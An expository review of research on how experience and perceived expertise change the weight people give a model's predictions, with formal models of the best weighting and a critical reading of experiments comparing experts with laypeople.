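# How Experience Changes the Way People Combine a Model's Prediction with Their Own Knowledge

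## The question, and three meanings of expertise

In decision support, a model makes a prediction and a person makes the decision. A radiologist reads a scan alongside a program's estimate of whether disease is present, a judge sees a risk score before setting bail, and a factory planner gets a sales forecast for every product. The person can usually follow the model, ignore it or settle somewhere in between. Psychologists have studied that choice since the 1950s, and economists, management researchers and computer scientists now study it too. One question is whether people with long experience in a domain make that choice better than newcomers.

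The planner's forecasting software extrapolates from past sales, and its data contain nothing about a promotion that marketing has told the planner is coming next month for one product. Leaving that product's forecast alone would be a mistake, and Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, accept a coming promotion as a good reason to change a forecast. But when they examined more than 60,000 forecasts in four British-based companies, they found that forecasters changed 75% of forecasts on average, and 91% at a food manufacturer, which was far more often than was good for the companies. Some changes were so small that Fildes and Goodwin suspected the forecasters of making them to show that they were still doing their job.

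The planner's knowledge of the promotion is private information. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) uses that term for data that only the human can use, and calls the data that the algorithm uses public information. The planner can usually see the public information too, for instance as a sales graph on the screen, so the planner's estimate and the software's are based partly on the same facts.

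But a fact that the planner knows and the software lacks counts as private information only if it has predictive value, and the planner often cannot tell whether it does. In the experiment reported in *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion events* (Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal, 2016), promotions raised sales by 50% on average. If the software predicts 400 units without a promotion, a planner who knows only that average should forecast 600. Suppose the planner then hears that a celebrity will front the campaign. Fildes and colleagues point out that some of the earlier promotions behind the 50% figure may have had celebrities too, so without data nobody can say whether this one justifies a forecast above 600.

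### Overrides and the weight of advice

An override is a final decision that departs from the model's recommendation. With yes-or-no decisions, overrides are easy to count and, once the right answer is known, easy to sort by whether the model was right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with AI advice on used-car listings, separates corrective overrides, where the AI was wrong, from detrimental ones, where it was right. Of two people who override equally often, one may mostly correct the AI's errors while the other mostly rejects good advice.

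With numerical estimates researchers can measure how far someone moved. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, ask people for an estimate, show them the advice, ask again, and compute

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Suppose the planner first estimates sales of 40 pallets for another product, which has no promotion coming. The software forecasts 60, and the planner settles on 45. The planner has moved 5 pallets across a gap of 20, so the weight is 0.25. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it. A few people move away from the advice or overshoot it, and Logg and colleagues set those weights to 0 and 1 respectively.

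Whether 0.25 was too little depends on how many pallets the product sells. The planner did well to hold back if it sells 42, but should have given the model more weight if it sells 62, because the forecast was then almost perfect. Over many cases, the best weight depends on how accurate the person and the model each are and how similar their errors are. For advice from one randomly chosen peer, a weight of about 0.5 (plain averaging) is a good rule, but Logg and colleagues report that people typically move only 30–35% of the way toward the advice.

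A study that reports only the average weight people give a forecast cannot show whether they are using private information. One planner might give the software's forecast a weight of 0.5 on every product. Another might adopt it outright on half the products and ignore it on the other half, where there are promotions. Both average 0.5, but only the second is using private information.

The measure also requires an estimate made before the advice appears. Workplaces seldom record one, and asking for it may change what people do next. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, had laypeople price New York apartments with a model's help. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's inner workings were worse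 at correcting those errors. In a third experiment, participants had to give a price before seeing the model, and they corrected the errors better than those in the first two. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that making their own estimate first helped people notice the apartments were odd.

### The broken leg

The classic example of when to override a model comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians with formulas in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Suppose a formula gives a high probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula has no term for broken legs, because they are so rare that the statistician's sample may not include one. Any sensible person would set the formula aside for the evening, even without data on fractures and cinema attendance, because they know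 that a leg in plaster would keep the professor at home. The planner's promotion is a milder case because, although it is also rare in the data and plainly relevant, the size of its effect is uncertain.

Meehl also warned that people see broken legs too often. A real one is rare and nearly decisive, while most facts that make a case feel special are common and far from decisive. Fildes and Goodwin illustrate how that feeling arises with a forecaster who attributes a jump in sales to customers stocking up before a price rise. Prices also rose the year before, but sales didn't jump, and the forecaster attributes that to high interest rates. Many such swings are random, but a person who finds an explanation for each one will find reasons to override the model in almost any case.

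The early studies Meehl reviewed give the warning some support. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a set of extracts from the book, describes one by Melton in which fourteen counselors predicted the first-year grades of 543 college students. They had just interviewed each student for at least 45 minutes and had test results that the formula left out. Counselors who knew the formula's prediction still tended to be less accurate than the formula, though the difference was borderline significant. The formula did help the weaker counselors, who predicted as well as the good ones once they could use it.

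Melton's counselors were graduate students, but a study by Sarbin, also among the extracts, suggests that inexperience was not to blame. Four of Sarbin's five counselors had doctorates, and all had considerable experience. Like Melton's, they interviewed the students and read long files, while a clerk put two numbers per student into an equation. The counselors' predictions correlated with grades at 0.35 and 0.69 in two groups of students, and the clerk's at 0.45 and 0.70. The difference was not significant, so the counselors' interviews and years of work did not make them measurably more accurate than the clerk.

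Meehl did not consider this conclusive about experts, because he knew too little about the skill and qualifications of the clinicians in the studies and because only five studies had assessed clinicians individually.

### Three measures of expertise

Part of that difficulty persists because researchers use "expert" for at least three different things.

Length of experience is the time a person has worked in the domain, or the number of cases they have handled. It is easy to record, but it measures exposure rather than learning. A physician can diagnose patients for many years, often without hearing how their cases turned out.

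Unaided accuracy is how well a person predicts without the model. Of the three meanings, it bears most directly on how much weight the person should give the model. It is also the hardest to establish, because it takes many cases with known outcomes. Meehl worried that a clinician who looked good in one study might be "merely the momentarily luckiest fellow" among equals, so he wanted researchers to follow the same clinicians over time.

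Perceived expertise is how expert people believe they are. It is probably so common because one question is enough to measure it. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) use it in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, a study of personal finance decisions, and state explicitly that their "experts" need not have credentials.

Some of these meanings of expertise go together. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman and colleagues (2011) ran workshops in which specialists rated themselves and one another. In the first three, with 13 to 24 people each, self-ratings correlated with colleagues' ratings at between 0.68 and 0.85, and colleagues' ratings correlated with years of experience at about 0.5. So people with long careers tend to be rated highly, both by themselves and by their colleagues.

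*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (2023) studied people forecasting whether published research findings would replicate. Exploratory analyses detected no relationship between forecasters' accuracy and their education, publications, training or experience. Accuracy did correlate moderately with numeracy scores and with self-rated expertise in statistics, so self-ratings have some value when people rate the relevant skill. The more accurate forecasters were also more likely to write that a claim lay outside their area.

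Familiarity with the tool is separate from expertise in the domain. A radiologist may have read scans for twenty years but first used the software last week. In one experiment, Logg and colleagues asked participants how certain they were that they knew what an algorithm is. US national security professionals scored only slightly higher than laypeople, and the difference was not statistically significant. Yet people who claimed more familiarity relied less on advice, whether it came from an algorithm or from humans. Researchers who don't account for familiarity could mistake its effect for an effect of domain experience.

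Published measures of expertise often mix these meanings. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reports a single score for "in-domain expertise", the average of 28 answers. For each of seven skills, people give their years of experience, how often they use the skill without AI, how confident they are in it, and how often they use AI for it. Someone with long experience who never uses AI could get the same score as a newcomer who uses it all day. The score correlates at 0.48 with willingness to trust and delegate to AI, and some of that correlation may come from the questions about AI use. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* relies on one question about how familiar people are with assessing used-car prices, and the answers could reflect practice or self-belief.

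Studies can reach opposite results without contradicting each other because they measure different kinds of expertise. Suppose one study finds that people with long careers follow a model more than beginners do, and another finds that people who rate their own expertise highly follow it less. Both can be true of the same workplace if some veterans rate themselves low and some beginners rate themselves high. Giving the model little weight is right for someone whose unaided judgment is more accurate than the model, but someone who only believes this about themselves should move a lot towards its prediction.

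### Two rival expectations

One view is that experience helps people use a model better. Experienced people hear about promotions, know which customers are about to leave, and recognise the odd apartment that the model will misprice. Fildes and colleagues report that more experienced forecasters made more accurate adjustments in a pharmaceutical company that Franses studied in 2014.

The other view is that experience mostly makes people more confident. Wolczynski and colleagues interpret the earlier literature as showing that people who feel more capable are less willing to defer, and that this feeling, more than skill itself, leads experts to discount advice. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of investment decisions with AI advice, fits this view. In an exploratory analysis, the 88 participants who described their investment experience as advanced or expert moved less towards the AI's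 advice than the 152 who chose beginner or intermediate. But the experienced group also rated the AI higher on moral trust, so they don't seem to have moved less because of a general suspicion of it.

Both views predict that experienced people will give the model less weight on average, so a lower average does little to distinguish them. The difference should appear in individual cases. If experience gives people information, they should depart from the model mainly where they have information the model lacks, and their final predictions should be more accurate as a result. If experience gives them confidence, they will depart from the model everywhere and lose accuracy wherever the model's prediction was better than their own judgment.

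Neither view depends on people disliking machines. Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgment over an algorithm's even when the algorithm is more accurate. Algorithm appreciation is the tendency to give the same advice more weight when it is labeled as coming from an algorithm rather than a person. The usual citation for aversion is a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. Logg and colleagues argue that others have claimed more from this paper than it showed. Its main finding was that people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Before seeing those mistakes, participants either preferred the algorithm or were indifferent.

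In the experiments by Logg and colleagues, laypeople guessing a stranger's weight from a photograph gave identical advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. In another task, 88% chose to stake a bonus on an algorithm's estimate rather than another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. People who favor their own judgment can therefore appear averse to algorithms. An expert who discounts all advice, as the security professionals did, may not be averse to algorithms in particular.

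Testing the two expectations is hard because researchers can almost never assign experience at random. In the study by Logg and colleagues, the security professionals were 67 men and 3 women with an average age of 46, and a government employee reached them through email lists. The laypeople were online workers with an average age of 39, and about half were women. Logg and colleagues acknowledge that the groups probably differed in many ways besides forecasting expertise. The problem also arises within a single profession, where senior people may get the harder cases and people who were bad at the job may have left it.

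Researchers can randomise the advice, the information or access to the tool. Wolczynski and colleagues randomly assigned people to an AI that always gave advice or to one that sometimes withheld it. Withholding some advice made people with high perceived expertise more likely to accept the advice they did get, and tended to make those with low perceived expertise less likely to accept it. Random assignment supports reading each effect as causal, but it does not establish that perceived expertise caused the difference between them, because people who think they are experts may also be older, richer or more used to handling money.

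## How much weight the model should get

In a simple case, a calculation shows that the weight a model's forecast should get depends on how much relevant information the person has that the model lacks, and on how much random error the person's judgment contains.

### The best weight

Sales of a product vary around their average partly for reasons that past data reveal, such as the season, and partly for reasons that only the planner knows, such as a promotion. The public part, P, and the private part, S, add up to the difference between sales and their average. We assume that P and S are independent and that each averages zero. The software reads the data perfectly, so it predicts P. The planner predicts P + S + e, where e is random error that averages zero and is independent of P and S. This error includes misreadings of the sales graph and misjudgments of the promotion.

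This is a simple case of what forecasting theorists call the partial information model. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (2025) sets out the general version, in which the outcome is a sum of independent signals and each signal is available to a particular subset of the experts. Here the signals are P, which the planner and the software share, and S, which only the planner has.

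Suppose the planner averages the two forecasts, with weight w on their own and 1 − w on the software's:

final forecast = w(P + S + e) + (1 − w)P = P + w(S + e).

Subtracting this from actual sales, P + S, leaves an error of (1 − w)S − we. Because S and e are independent, the mean squared error is

(1 − w)² var(S) + w² var(e).

The term with var(S) is the cost of leaving out some of the private information, and the term with var(e) is the cost of letting in some of the planner's random error. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best compromise:

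w = var(S) ÷ (var(S) + var(e)).

The best weight of advice is 1 − w. The formula is a special case of a rule that Bates and Granger proposed in 1969. Under that rule, a forecaster corrects two forecasts for bias and then gives more weight to the one with the smaller squared errors (summarised in *Quantitative Methods in Finance*, 2026).

P drops out of the formula because the software already supplies it. A planner with no private information should therefore get no weight, even after twenty years of reading sales graphs. Misreading the graphs can still lower a planner's weight, because those mistakes add to e. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes avoiding this by asking people only how much the model should adjust its forecast for what they alone know. In theory, this method helps more when people make larger random errors in handling public information, and it doesn't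 help at all when forecasters are perfectly consistent.

### A worked example

In this example, the planner has private information about half the products. It concerns something that typically moves their sales by about 20 pallets, so var(S) = 400. For the other half, S = 0. The planner's random error is typically about 10 pallets for every product, which is a variance of 100. Real sales also vary in ways nobody can foresee, but that would add the same amount to every figure below.

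The software alone has a mean squared error of 400 on half the products and zero on the rest, for an average of 200. The planner alone has an average error of 100. The best weight on the planner's own estimate is 0.8 where there is private information and 0 where there isn't, which gives errors of 80 and 0, an average of 40. If the planner uses one weight for every product, the best is 2/3, which gives an average error of 66.7.

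The table compares this with a company where private information occurs in only 1 case in 20.

| Mean squared error | Private information in half the cases | Private information in 1 case in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 200 | 20 |
| Person alone | 100 | 100 |
| Weight of 2/3 on the person in every case | 66.7 | 46.7 |
| Best constant weight on the person | 66.7 (weight 2/3) | 16.7 (weight 1/6) |
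| Right weight in each case | 40 | 4 |

A planner who gives their own forecast a weight of 2/3 ends up with a third of the software's error in one company and more than twice its error in the other, despite being equally skilled in both. At this weight, the planner does as well as the software alone when they have private information in 1 case in 8.

Constant weighting, also called naïve advice weighting, means giving the model the same weight in every case. The online experiment in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* found that people lean towards it. In the half-and-half example, it loses 26.7 points compared with the right weights, and five-sixths of that loss comes from the products where the planner had nothing to add. Constant weighting may still be the best option for someone who can't tell which cases involve private information, although a large disagreement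 with the software is a clue that a case does. If S and e follow bell curves, a gap of 40 pallets is very unlikely to come from random error alone.

The example also shows that unaided accuracy can be a poor guide to how much weight a person deserves. At the company where private information is rare, a veteran planner might read the sales graph almost perfectly, with an error variance of 1, but never hear about promotions. A newcomer might read it with an error variance of 100 but hear about every promotion. Working alone, the veteran would have an error of 21 and the newcomer 100. The software's error by itself is 20. The veteran has nothing to add to it, while the newcomer can help reduce the error to 4.

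### Why a low weight of advice is not in itself an error

In the cases with private information, the best weight of advice is 0.2. Logg and colleagues report that people typically move 30–35% of the way toward a peer's advice, and someone who moved that far toward the software would be following it slightly too much. Automation neglect means giving a model's signal too little weight relative to one's own, so researchers can't diagnose it from a low weight alone. They also need to estimate what the person knew and how accurately they judged it.

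A planner can give their own forecast the correct average weight and still make poor decisions. In the half-and-half example, a planner who uses a weight of 0.8 with private information and 0 without it averages 0.4 and scores 40. One who uses 0.4 throughout scores 88, and the extra 48 points come entirely from failing to tell the two kinds of case apart. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar distinction for people who choose between an AI's recommendation and a human's. It separates reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too much or too little overall, from discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell cases where the AI is better from those where the human is.

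Whether a low weight does harm also depends on the alternative. If the planner would otherwise have no software, even a small weight on its forecast helps, and in this model any weight of advice up to twice the best one is better than ignoring the forecast. But if the company could use the software alone, the planner has to forecast better than the software does. The planner with a weight of 2/3 does not do so where private information is rare.

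### What experience could change

Promotions affect sales even when the planner doesn't hear about them, and a veteran with friends in marketing probably hears about more of them. In the half-and-half example, the lowest achievable error is 200 for a planner who hears about none of the promotions, 120 for one who hears about half, and 40 for one who hears about all. So experience can justify departing from the model more often. In principle, researchers can use past decisions to measure how much a planner's knowledge adds to the model's predictions. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) defines the value that human decisions add to the information already in an AI's predictions, and the same measure can be used for the value that the predictions add to human decisions.

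Experience could also reduce random error. Halving the variance of e in the example lowers the best achievable error from 40 to 22.2 and raises the right weight in the promotion cases from 0.8 to 0.89. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) separated three influences on accuracy in a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015: systematic bias, information that moves forecasts in line with outcomes, and noise that is unrelated to outcomes. Training in probabilistic reasoning, working in teams, and putting the top 2% of forecasters together were each associated with better accuracy, mainly through less noise. But none of these is domain experience, and the organisers chose varied questions so that specialised knowledge would matter little. The results may therefore understate what private information contributes in a job like the planner's.

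Recognising the cases where private information matters is a separate skill. It reduces the error from 66.7 to 40, even if the planner learns no new facts about promotions and judges them no more precisely. A planner without this skill would have to halve the variance of their random error to do equally well.

That recognition depends partly on knowing what information the model uses. If the software's forecast already accounts for a promotion, a planner who raises the forecast for it counts the effect twice. Users often know little about how a model reaches its recommendation, and Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2026) argue in *Inertial Updating with General Information* that standard Bayesian updating isn't defined in that situation. Knowing more may not be enough. They cite an experiment with AI recommendations in which people who knew how the recommendations were produced changed their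 beliefs almost exactly as much as people who didn't.

Experience may also make people more confident, which changes the weight they use but not the weight they should use. Suppose a planner believes their error variance is 25 when it is really 100, and so gives their own forecast a weight of 0.94 instead of 0.8. In the promotion cases, this raises the error only from 80 to 90. If the planner also wrongly believes they have private information about the other products and uses the same weight there, the error on those products rises from 0 to 89. In this example, overestimating one's precision adds much less error than seeing private information where there is none.

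### When the model and the person share evidence

So far we have assumed that the software interprets the public data perfectly. Real models miss some patterns in the data and find others that people overlook. A person's own reading of the public data may therefore deserve some weight, and the model's prediction may reflect information the person lacks. The right weight for the model now also depends on how much its evidence overlaps with the person's.

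*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) starts its analysis with an ideal user, a perfect Bayesian who knows how reliable each source is and how the sources are related, and who combines them by the rules of probability. Extra information never makes this user's decisions worse on average, because the user can always ignore it and changes a decision only when the change is better in expectation.

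Real users rarely know how their own evidence relates to the model's. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two flags based on independent evidence raise it to 83.1%. If the doctor and the AI read the same X-ray and always make the same mistakes, the second flag adds nothing and the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who treated the two flags as independent would be far too sure that the patient had the disease. This error is signal dependence neglect, which Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect.

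They show that the benefit of advice is the difference between two quantities:

gain from the AI's advice = value of its added information − cost of misusing it.

The value of the added information is how much it would reduce a perfect Bayesian's error. For squared error, the error from misusing the information is the average squared distance between the person's actual decision and the perfect Bayesian's. Advice does harm when this error is larger than the reduction the perfect Bayesian would get.

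To find out when this happens, Amin and colleagues model the evidence as a pool of equally informative clues. The person averages the clues they have, and the AI averages its own. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how precise each average is, but treats the two as independent and so counts the shared clues twice.

Suppose the error variance is 100 before anyone sees a clue, the person's nine clues reduce it to 50, and the person already has two-thirds of the AI's clues. The formulas then give these mean squared errors, against 50 for the person alone:

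| Clues the AI has | AI alone | Person who ignores the overlap | Perfect Bayesian with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75 | 51.0 | 48.9 |
| 6 | 60 | 50 | 47.5 |
| 9 | 50 | 48.1 | 45.5 |
| 12 | 42.9 | 46.0 | 42.3 |

The three-clue AI has one clue that is new to the person, which a perfect Bayesian could use. A person who counts the other two twice ends up slightly worse off than without the AI. With nine clues, the person and the AI together do better than either alone, which is called complementarity. With twelve, the AI alone does better than the person with its help. If the overlap were below one half, any AI, however weak, would help the person.

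Above one half, the AI helps only if its precision (one divided by the variance of its error) exceeds

(precision of prior knowledge + precision of the person's evidence) × (2λ − 1).

The threshold rises with the person's own precision. With two-thirds overlap, someone with nine clues benefits from an AI with more than six, while someone with eighteen needs one with more than nine. Even a perfect Bayesian gains less from a given AI the more they already know. Both results assume a fixed overlap, but experience could change it. Learning to read more of the data the AI uses increases the overlap, while acquiring private information doesn't change it.

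Amin and colleagues also argue that the overlap stays roughly constant as AI improves, as long as the AI keeps drawing clues at random from the same pool. If people keep double-counting, the AI eventually does better alone than with them. That conclusion depends on people making no other mistake. The people in this model know exactly how accurate the AI is, but real users may also trust it too little. Amin and colleagues cite an experiment with radiologists as evidence of double-counting, while Dominiak and colleagues cite it as evidence that radiologists underweight AI predictions.

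Underweighting advice is a safer mistake than overweighting it. Whitmeyer's (2023) *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* gives an example equivalent to an investment that returns 20 if it succeeds and loses 30 if it fails, and so is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 60%. An investor starts at 50% and gets advice that justifies raising this to about 56%, so should still decline. An investor who overreacts and raises the estimate to 62.5% will invest and lose about 1.9 on average, while one who underreacts will decline and lose nothing. An underreacting investor may also decline when the advice justifies 70%, but is then no worse off than without advice. Whitmeyer credits earlier work with showing that, in general, people who underreact can miss opportunities but are never worse off on average with some information than with none.

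Even someone who combines evidence correctly may not know how good the model is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, examine when such a person can be certain that using the model will reduce their expected error. If the person's errors and the model's are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, the person only needs to know that the model's predictions have at least some minimum correlation with the truth. If the errors are positively correlated, the model has to be better or the person's own judgment noisier for a gain to be certain, so a more accurate person needs a better model.

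Byun and Wilder examined two datasets using forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-5 models, and human and model errors were positively correlated in both. The correlation was 0.96 for a set of general forecasting questions and 0.22 for predictions of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. Combining the forecasts cautiously enough to guarantee a gain reduced the error of recalibrated human forecasts by about 3% for the survey experiments and made no visible difference for the forecasting questions. A person willing to accept a probable gain instead of a guaranteed one could reasonably give the model more weight.

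## Experiments comparing experts with laypeople

The simplest way to test whether experts treat a prediction differently is to give experts and laypeople the same questions and advice, as Logg and colleagues did in 2016 in Experiment 4 of *Algorithm appreciation*. Wolczynski and colleagues cite it as evidence that professional forecasters discount algorithms and become less accurate as a result. The experiment is good evidence that these professionals relied less on the advice than laypeople did, but much weaker evidence that this made them less accurate.

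### National security professionals and online workers

The experts were 70 people who worked in US national security, and the laypeople were 301 online workers. Each person estimated the weight of a stranger in a photograph and the probability that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016. They also answered two political questions. One asked for the probability that a North American country, the EU or one of its members would impose sanctions over a cyberattack or cyber espionage before the end of 2016. The other asked for the probability that the United Kingdom would invoke Article 50, the formal start of leaving the EU, before July 2017. Logg and colleagues expected the national security workers to feel more expert than the laypeople on the political questions, and both groups to feel inexpert on the other two.

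After each first estimate, people saw advice and could change their answer. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it came from another person or, for the three events, from forecasters in a tournament. The numbers were the same under both labels. The advice on the three events came from people competing in the Good Judgment Open, an online forecasting tournament, and the advice on the photograph was the average guess of 415 people in an older study. So the "algorithm" did little more than average human estimates.

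The professionals gave the advice much less weight than the laypeople did (standardised difference d = 0.60), and less than the 0.3 typical in such experiments. Laypeople changed their estimates more when they thought the advice came from an algorithm, while the professionals changed theirs little under either label. This difference in response to the label was statistically significant but smaller (d = 0.23), so the professionals' reluctance was mostly towards advice in general. Logg and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2011 study by Jacobson and others, in which practising attorneys gave less weight than law students to advice about verdicts.

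Laypeople also discount advice, though less than the professionals in Experiment 4 did. In a further experiment by Logg and colleagues, 671 people guessed a weight from a photograph. Some then saw the guess of one randomly chosen person and weighted it at 0.24, when plain averaging would have meant 0.5. Others saw an algorithm's estimate based on 314 people's guesses and weighted it at only 0.34, although Logg and colleagues argue that they should have adopted it outright.

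### Did the professionals lose accuracy?

Logg and colleagues measured accuracy on the three events with the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast. On their scale, 0 is perfect, 2 is the worst, and always answering 50% scores 0.50. The professionals and laypeople scored about the same when the advice was labeled as coming from human forecasters, but the laypeople were more accurate when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals lowered their accuracy by discounting the advice.

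But the advice was not very good.

| Event | Advice | Outcome | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla delivers more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016 | 20% | No (76,230) | 0.08 |
| Sanctions over a cyberattack or cyber espionage by the end of 2016 | 12% | Yes, on 29 December | 1.55 |
| UK invokes Article 50 before July 2017 | 54% | Yes, on 29 March | 0.42 |

The three scores average 0.68, so a person who adopted all the advice would have done worse than one who answered 50% every time. Someone who started at 50% on each question and moved halfway to the advice would have worsened from 0.50 to 0.55. Giving the advice more weight could still improve the scores of people whose first estimates were bad enough. A person who started at 70% for Tesla, 30% for sanctions and 40% for Article 50, for example, would have improved from 0.89 to 0.74 by moving halfway. The effect of taking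 the advice therefore depended on people's first estimates. The published accuracy analysis compares the groups' scores but doesn't show how much each group's score improved or worsened after revision.

The results for the two labels also fit the explanation only partly. Laypeople gave human advice less weight than algorithmic advice, which would explain why the two groups' accuracy differed less under the human label. But averaged over both groups, the label made almost no difference to accuracy, so if laypeople did better under the algorithm label, the professionals must have done somewhat worse. Discounting can't explain why the professionals' accuracy changed, because they seem to have given the advice about the same low weight under both labels. The change might be due to chance, since the interaction was only just significant (p = 0.042).

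A more basic problem is that the 371 people forecast the same three events, two of which nearly went the other way. If the sanctions had come three days later, the advice on them would have scored 0.03 instead of 1.55, and people who followed it would have looked wise. If Tesla had delivered 3,771 more cars, the advice on Tesla would have scored 1.28 instead of 0.08. The experiment needed more events, because additional participants would still have been forecasting the same three.

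In the photograph task, the advice was 163 pounds and the person weighed 164, so almost anyone whose first guess was off by more than a pound or two would have improved it by moving towards the advice. Working in national security does not help someone guess a stranger's weight, so a professional who held back there was making a mistake. On the sanctions question, a security professional who had reason to expect sanctions was right to resist a forecast of 12%, but the experiment does not show whether any of them had such a reason.

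It is also unclear how expert the professionals were. Both groups rated how often they made forecasts at work, from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (several times a day). The professionals averaged 3.7 and the laypeople 2.3, so many of the professionals evidently did not forecast often. Logg and colleagues selected them by occupation, not by how accurately they forecast without advice. The groups also differed in age, sex, recruitment and the prize they competed for (an iPad for the professionals and $10 for the online workers). Any of these differences might have affected how willing people were to revise an answer.

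### Baseball fans and overconfidence

Overconfidence is a common explanation for why people who know more would take less advice. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) provided early and much-cited evidence in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*. They gave people a quiz on the rules of baseball and then asked which of three players had won the Most Valuable Player award in each of 19 years. Participants could see each player's batting average, home runs and runs batted in, and his team's place in the final standings. They also learned that a simple rule, always choosing the player whose team finished highest, would be right about 75% of the time.

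*The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005) describes the results again, nearly twenty years later. It reports that people who had done badly on the quiz used the rule more and picked significantly more winners than people who had done well, even though those who had done well were more confident in their picks.

The rule was hard to outperform. If it is right in 75% of years, the other two players win in only 25%, so a fan who departs from it in years chosen more or less at random will be right at most a quarter of the time in those years. To gain from departing, the fan has to recognise the years in which the rule fails. A quiz on the rules of the game doesn't measure that skill, so the knowledgeable group may have had no advantage at the task.

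This is better evidence of lost accuracy than the three forecasts in Experiment 4, because there were 19 awards and the rule had a known success rate. People could also apply the rule themselves to information in front of them, so a dislike of machines probably doesn't explain why they neglected it. But Arkes and colleagues did not assign baseball knowledge at random, and the people who knew the game well may have ignored the rule for reasons other than confidence, such as enjoying working out the answers. Increasing people's motivation to do well made them use the rule less, which suggests that they did not neglect it out of laziness.

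Sieck and Arkes tried to test overconfidence directly by reducing it. Participants played new attorneys predicting whether a potential juror thought a terminally ill patient should be allowed to die. They had five facts from a real survey about each juror, such as age and attendance at religious services. In most versions of the task, they could also click a button to see a statistical equation's prediction, which was right for 74% of new cases.

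In the first experiment, with 114 students, those who had the button clicked it in only 30–43% of cases, depending on the group. They were right 65% of the time, compared with 61–62% for students without the equation. Afterwards, they estimated how often they had been right when they disagreed with the equation. Students who had received feedback during practice guessed 49% on average, and those who had not guessed 61%. The actual figure was about 25% in both groups. One participant wrote of the equation, "If they did differ, however, I still went with my gut feeling."

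Telling students the right answer after each of 120 practice cases didn't reduce their overconfidence, and neither did showing them a graph comparing their confidence with their accuracy. In the third experiment, 38 students had to study such a graph and then answer questions about it from memory, including how far they should lower or raise their confidence. They later opened the equation in 68% of cases, compared with 48% for a control group, and were right 68% of the time, compared with 64% for the control group.

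This supports the view that overconfidence causes people to neglect good advice, although the evidence is less direct than it looks. Average confidence while using the equation was 74% in both groups, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank because accuracy rose. Sieck and Arkes had expected this, because people who look at the equation more often may gain confidence from it. The evidence that the exercise lowers confidence comes from a separate check without the equation, where average confidence fell from 75% to 71%. In the first experiment, students who liked statistics opened the equation much more often (a correlation of 0.54), but the relationship was weaker in the second experiment and not significant in the third.

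None of these participants had special expertise, so the experiments don't show whether experts discount advice because they are overconfident. Sieck and Arkes cite one study that comes closer to answering this. Whitecotton (1996) asked professional financial analysts how confident they were in their ability to forecast company earnings, and the more confident analysts later relied less on a decision aid. This is again a correlation, and some of the confident analysts may have been better forecasters.

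Experience does not always make people overconfident. Sieck and Arkes describe a 1987 study in which Keren asked bridge players for the probability that they would make their contracts. Expert players were extremely well calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities matched how often they succeeded, while less experienced players were overconfident. Expert bridge players have played thousands of hands and learned the result of each within minutes. National security analysts have much less chance to correct their confidence through experience, because they may wait years to learn whether a forecast was right.

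### Local renters and experienced investors

Experts can also change their estimates less simply because their first estimates are closer to the advice. In *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (2020), McGrath, Mehta and colleagues asked 95 people, mostly students and researchers, to estimate the monthly rent of seven apartments in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Participants gave a first estimate, saw a model's prediction, usually with a graph of its uncertainty, and then gave a second estimate. The 67 participants who had lived off campus in or around Cambridge changed their estimates less than the others did, but their first estimates had also been closer to the model's.

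If the model predicts $2,500, a local who starts at $2,300 and a newcomer who starts at $2,100 might both move halfway toward it. The local then moves $100 and the newcomer $200, although both give the model a weight of 0.5. Comparing only the dollar amounts would make the local seem half as responsive to the model. In the experiment, the two groups' second estimates were about equally far from the model's prediction. Because the locals had started closer, this suggests that they gave the model somewhat less weight, but the difference is smaller than the dollar amounts imply.

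McGrath and colleagues conclude that the model allowed people without local experience to perform as well as those with it, but they measured performance by agreement with the model. The apartments were hypothetical, and the researchers used the model's predictions as the true prices when they awarded bonuses. Participants knew only the floor area and the number of bedrooms, both of which the model used, so someone who knew which streets were expensive could not use that knowledge. The model came from 75 listings collected in November 2019, and people took part between July and September 2020. A local who corrected for changes in rents between those dates would have lost points.

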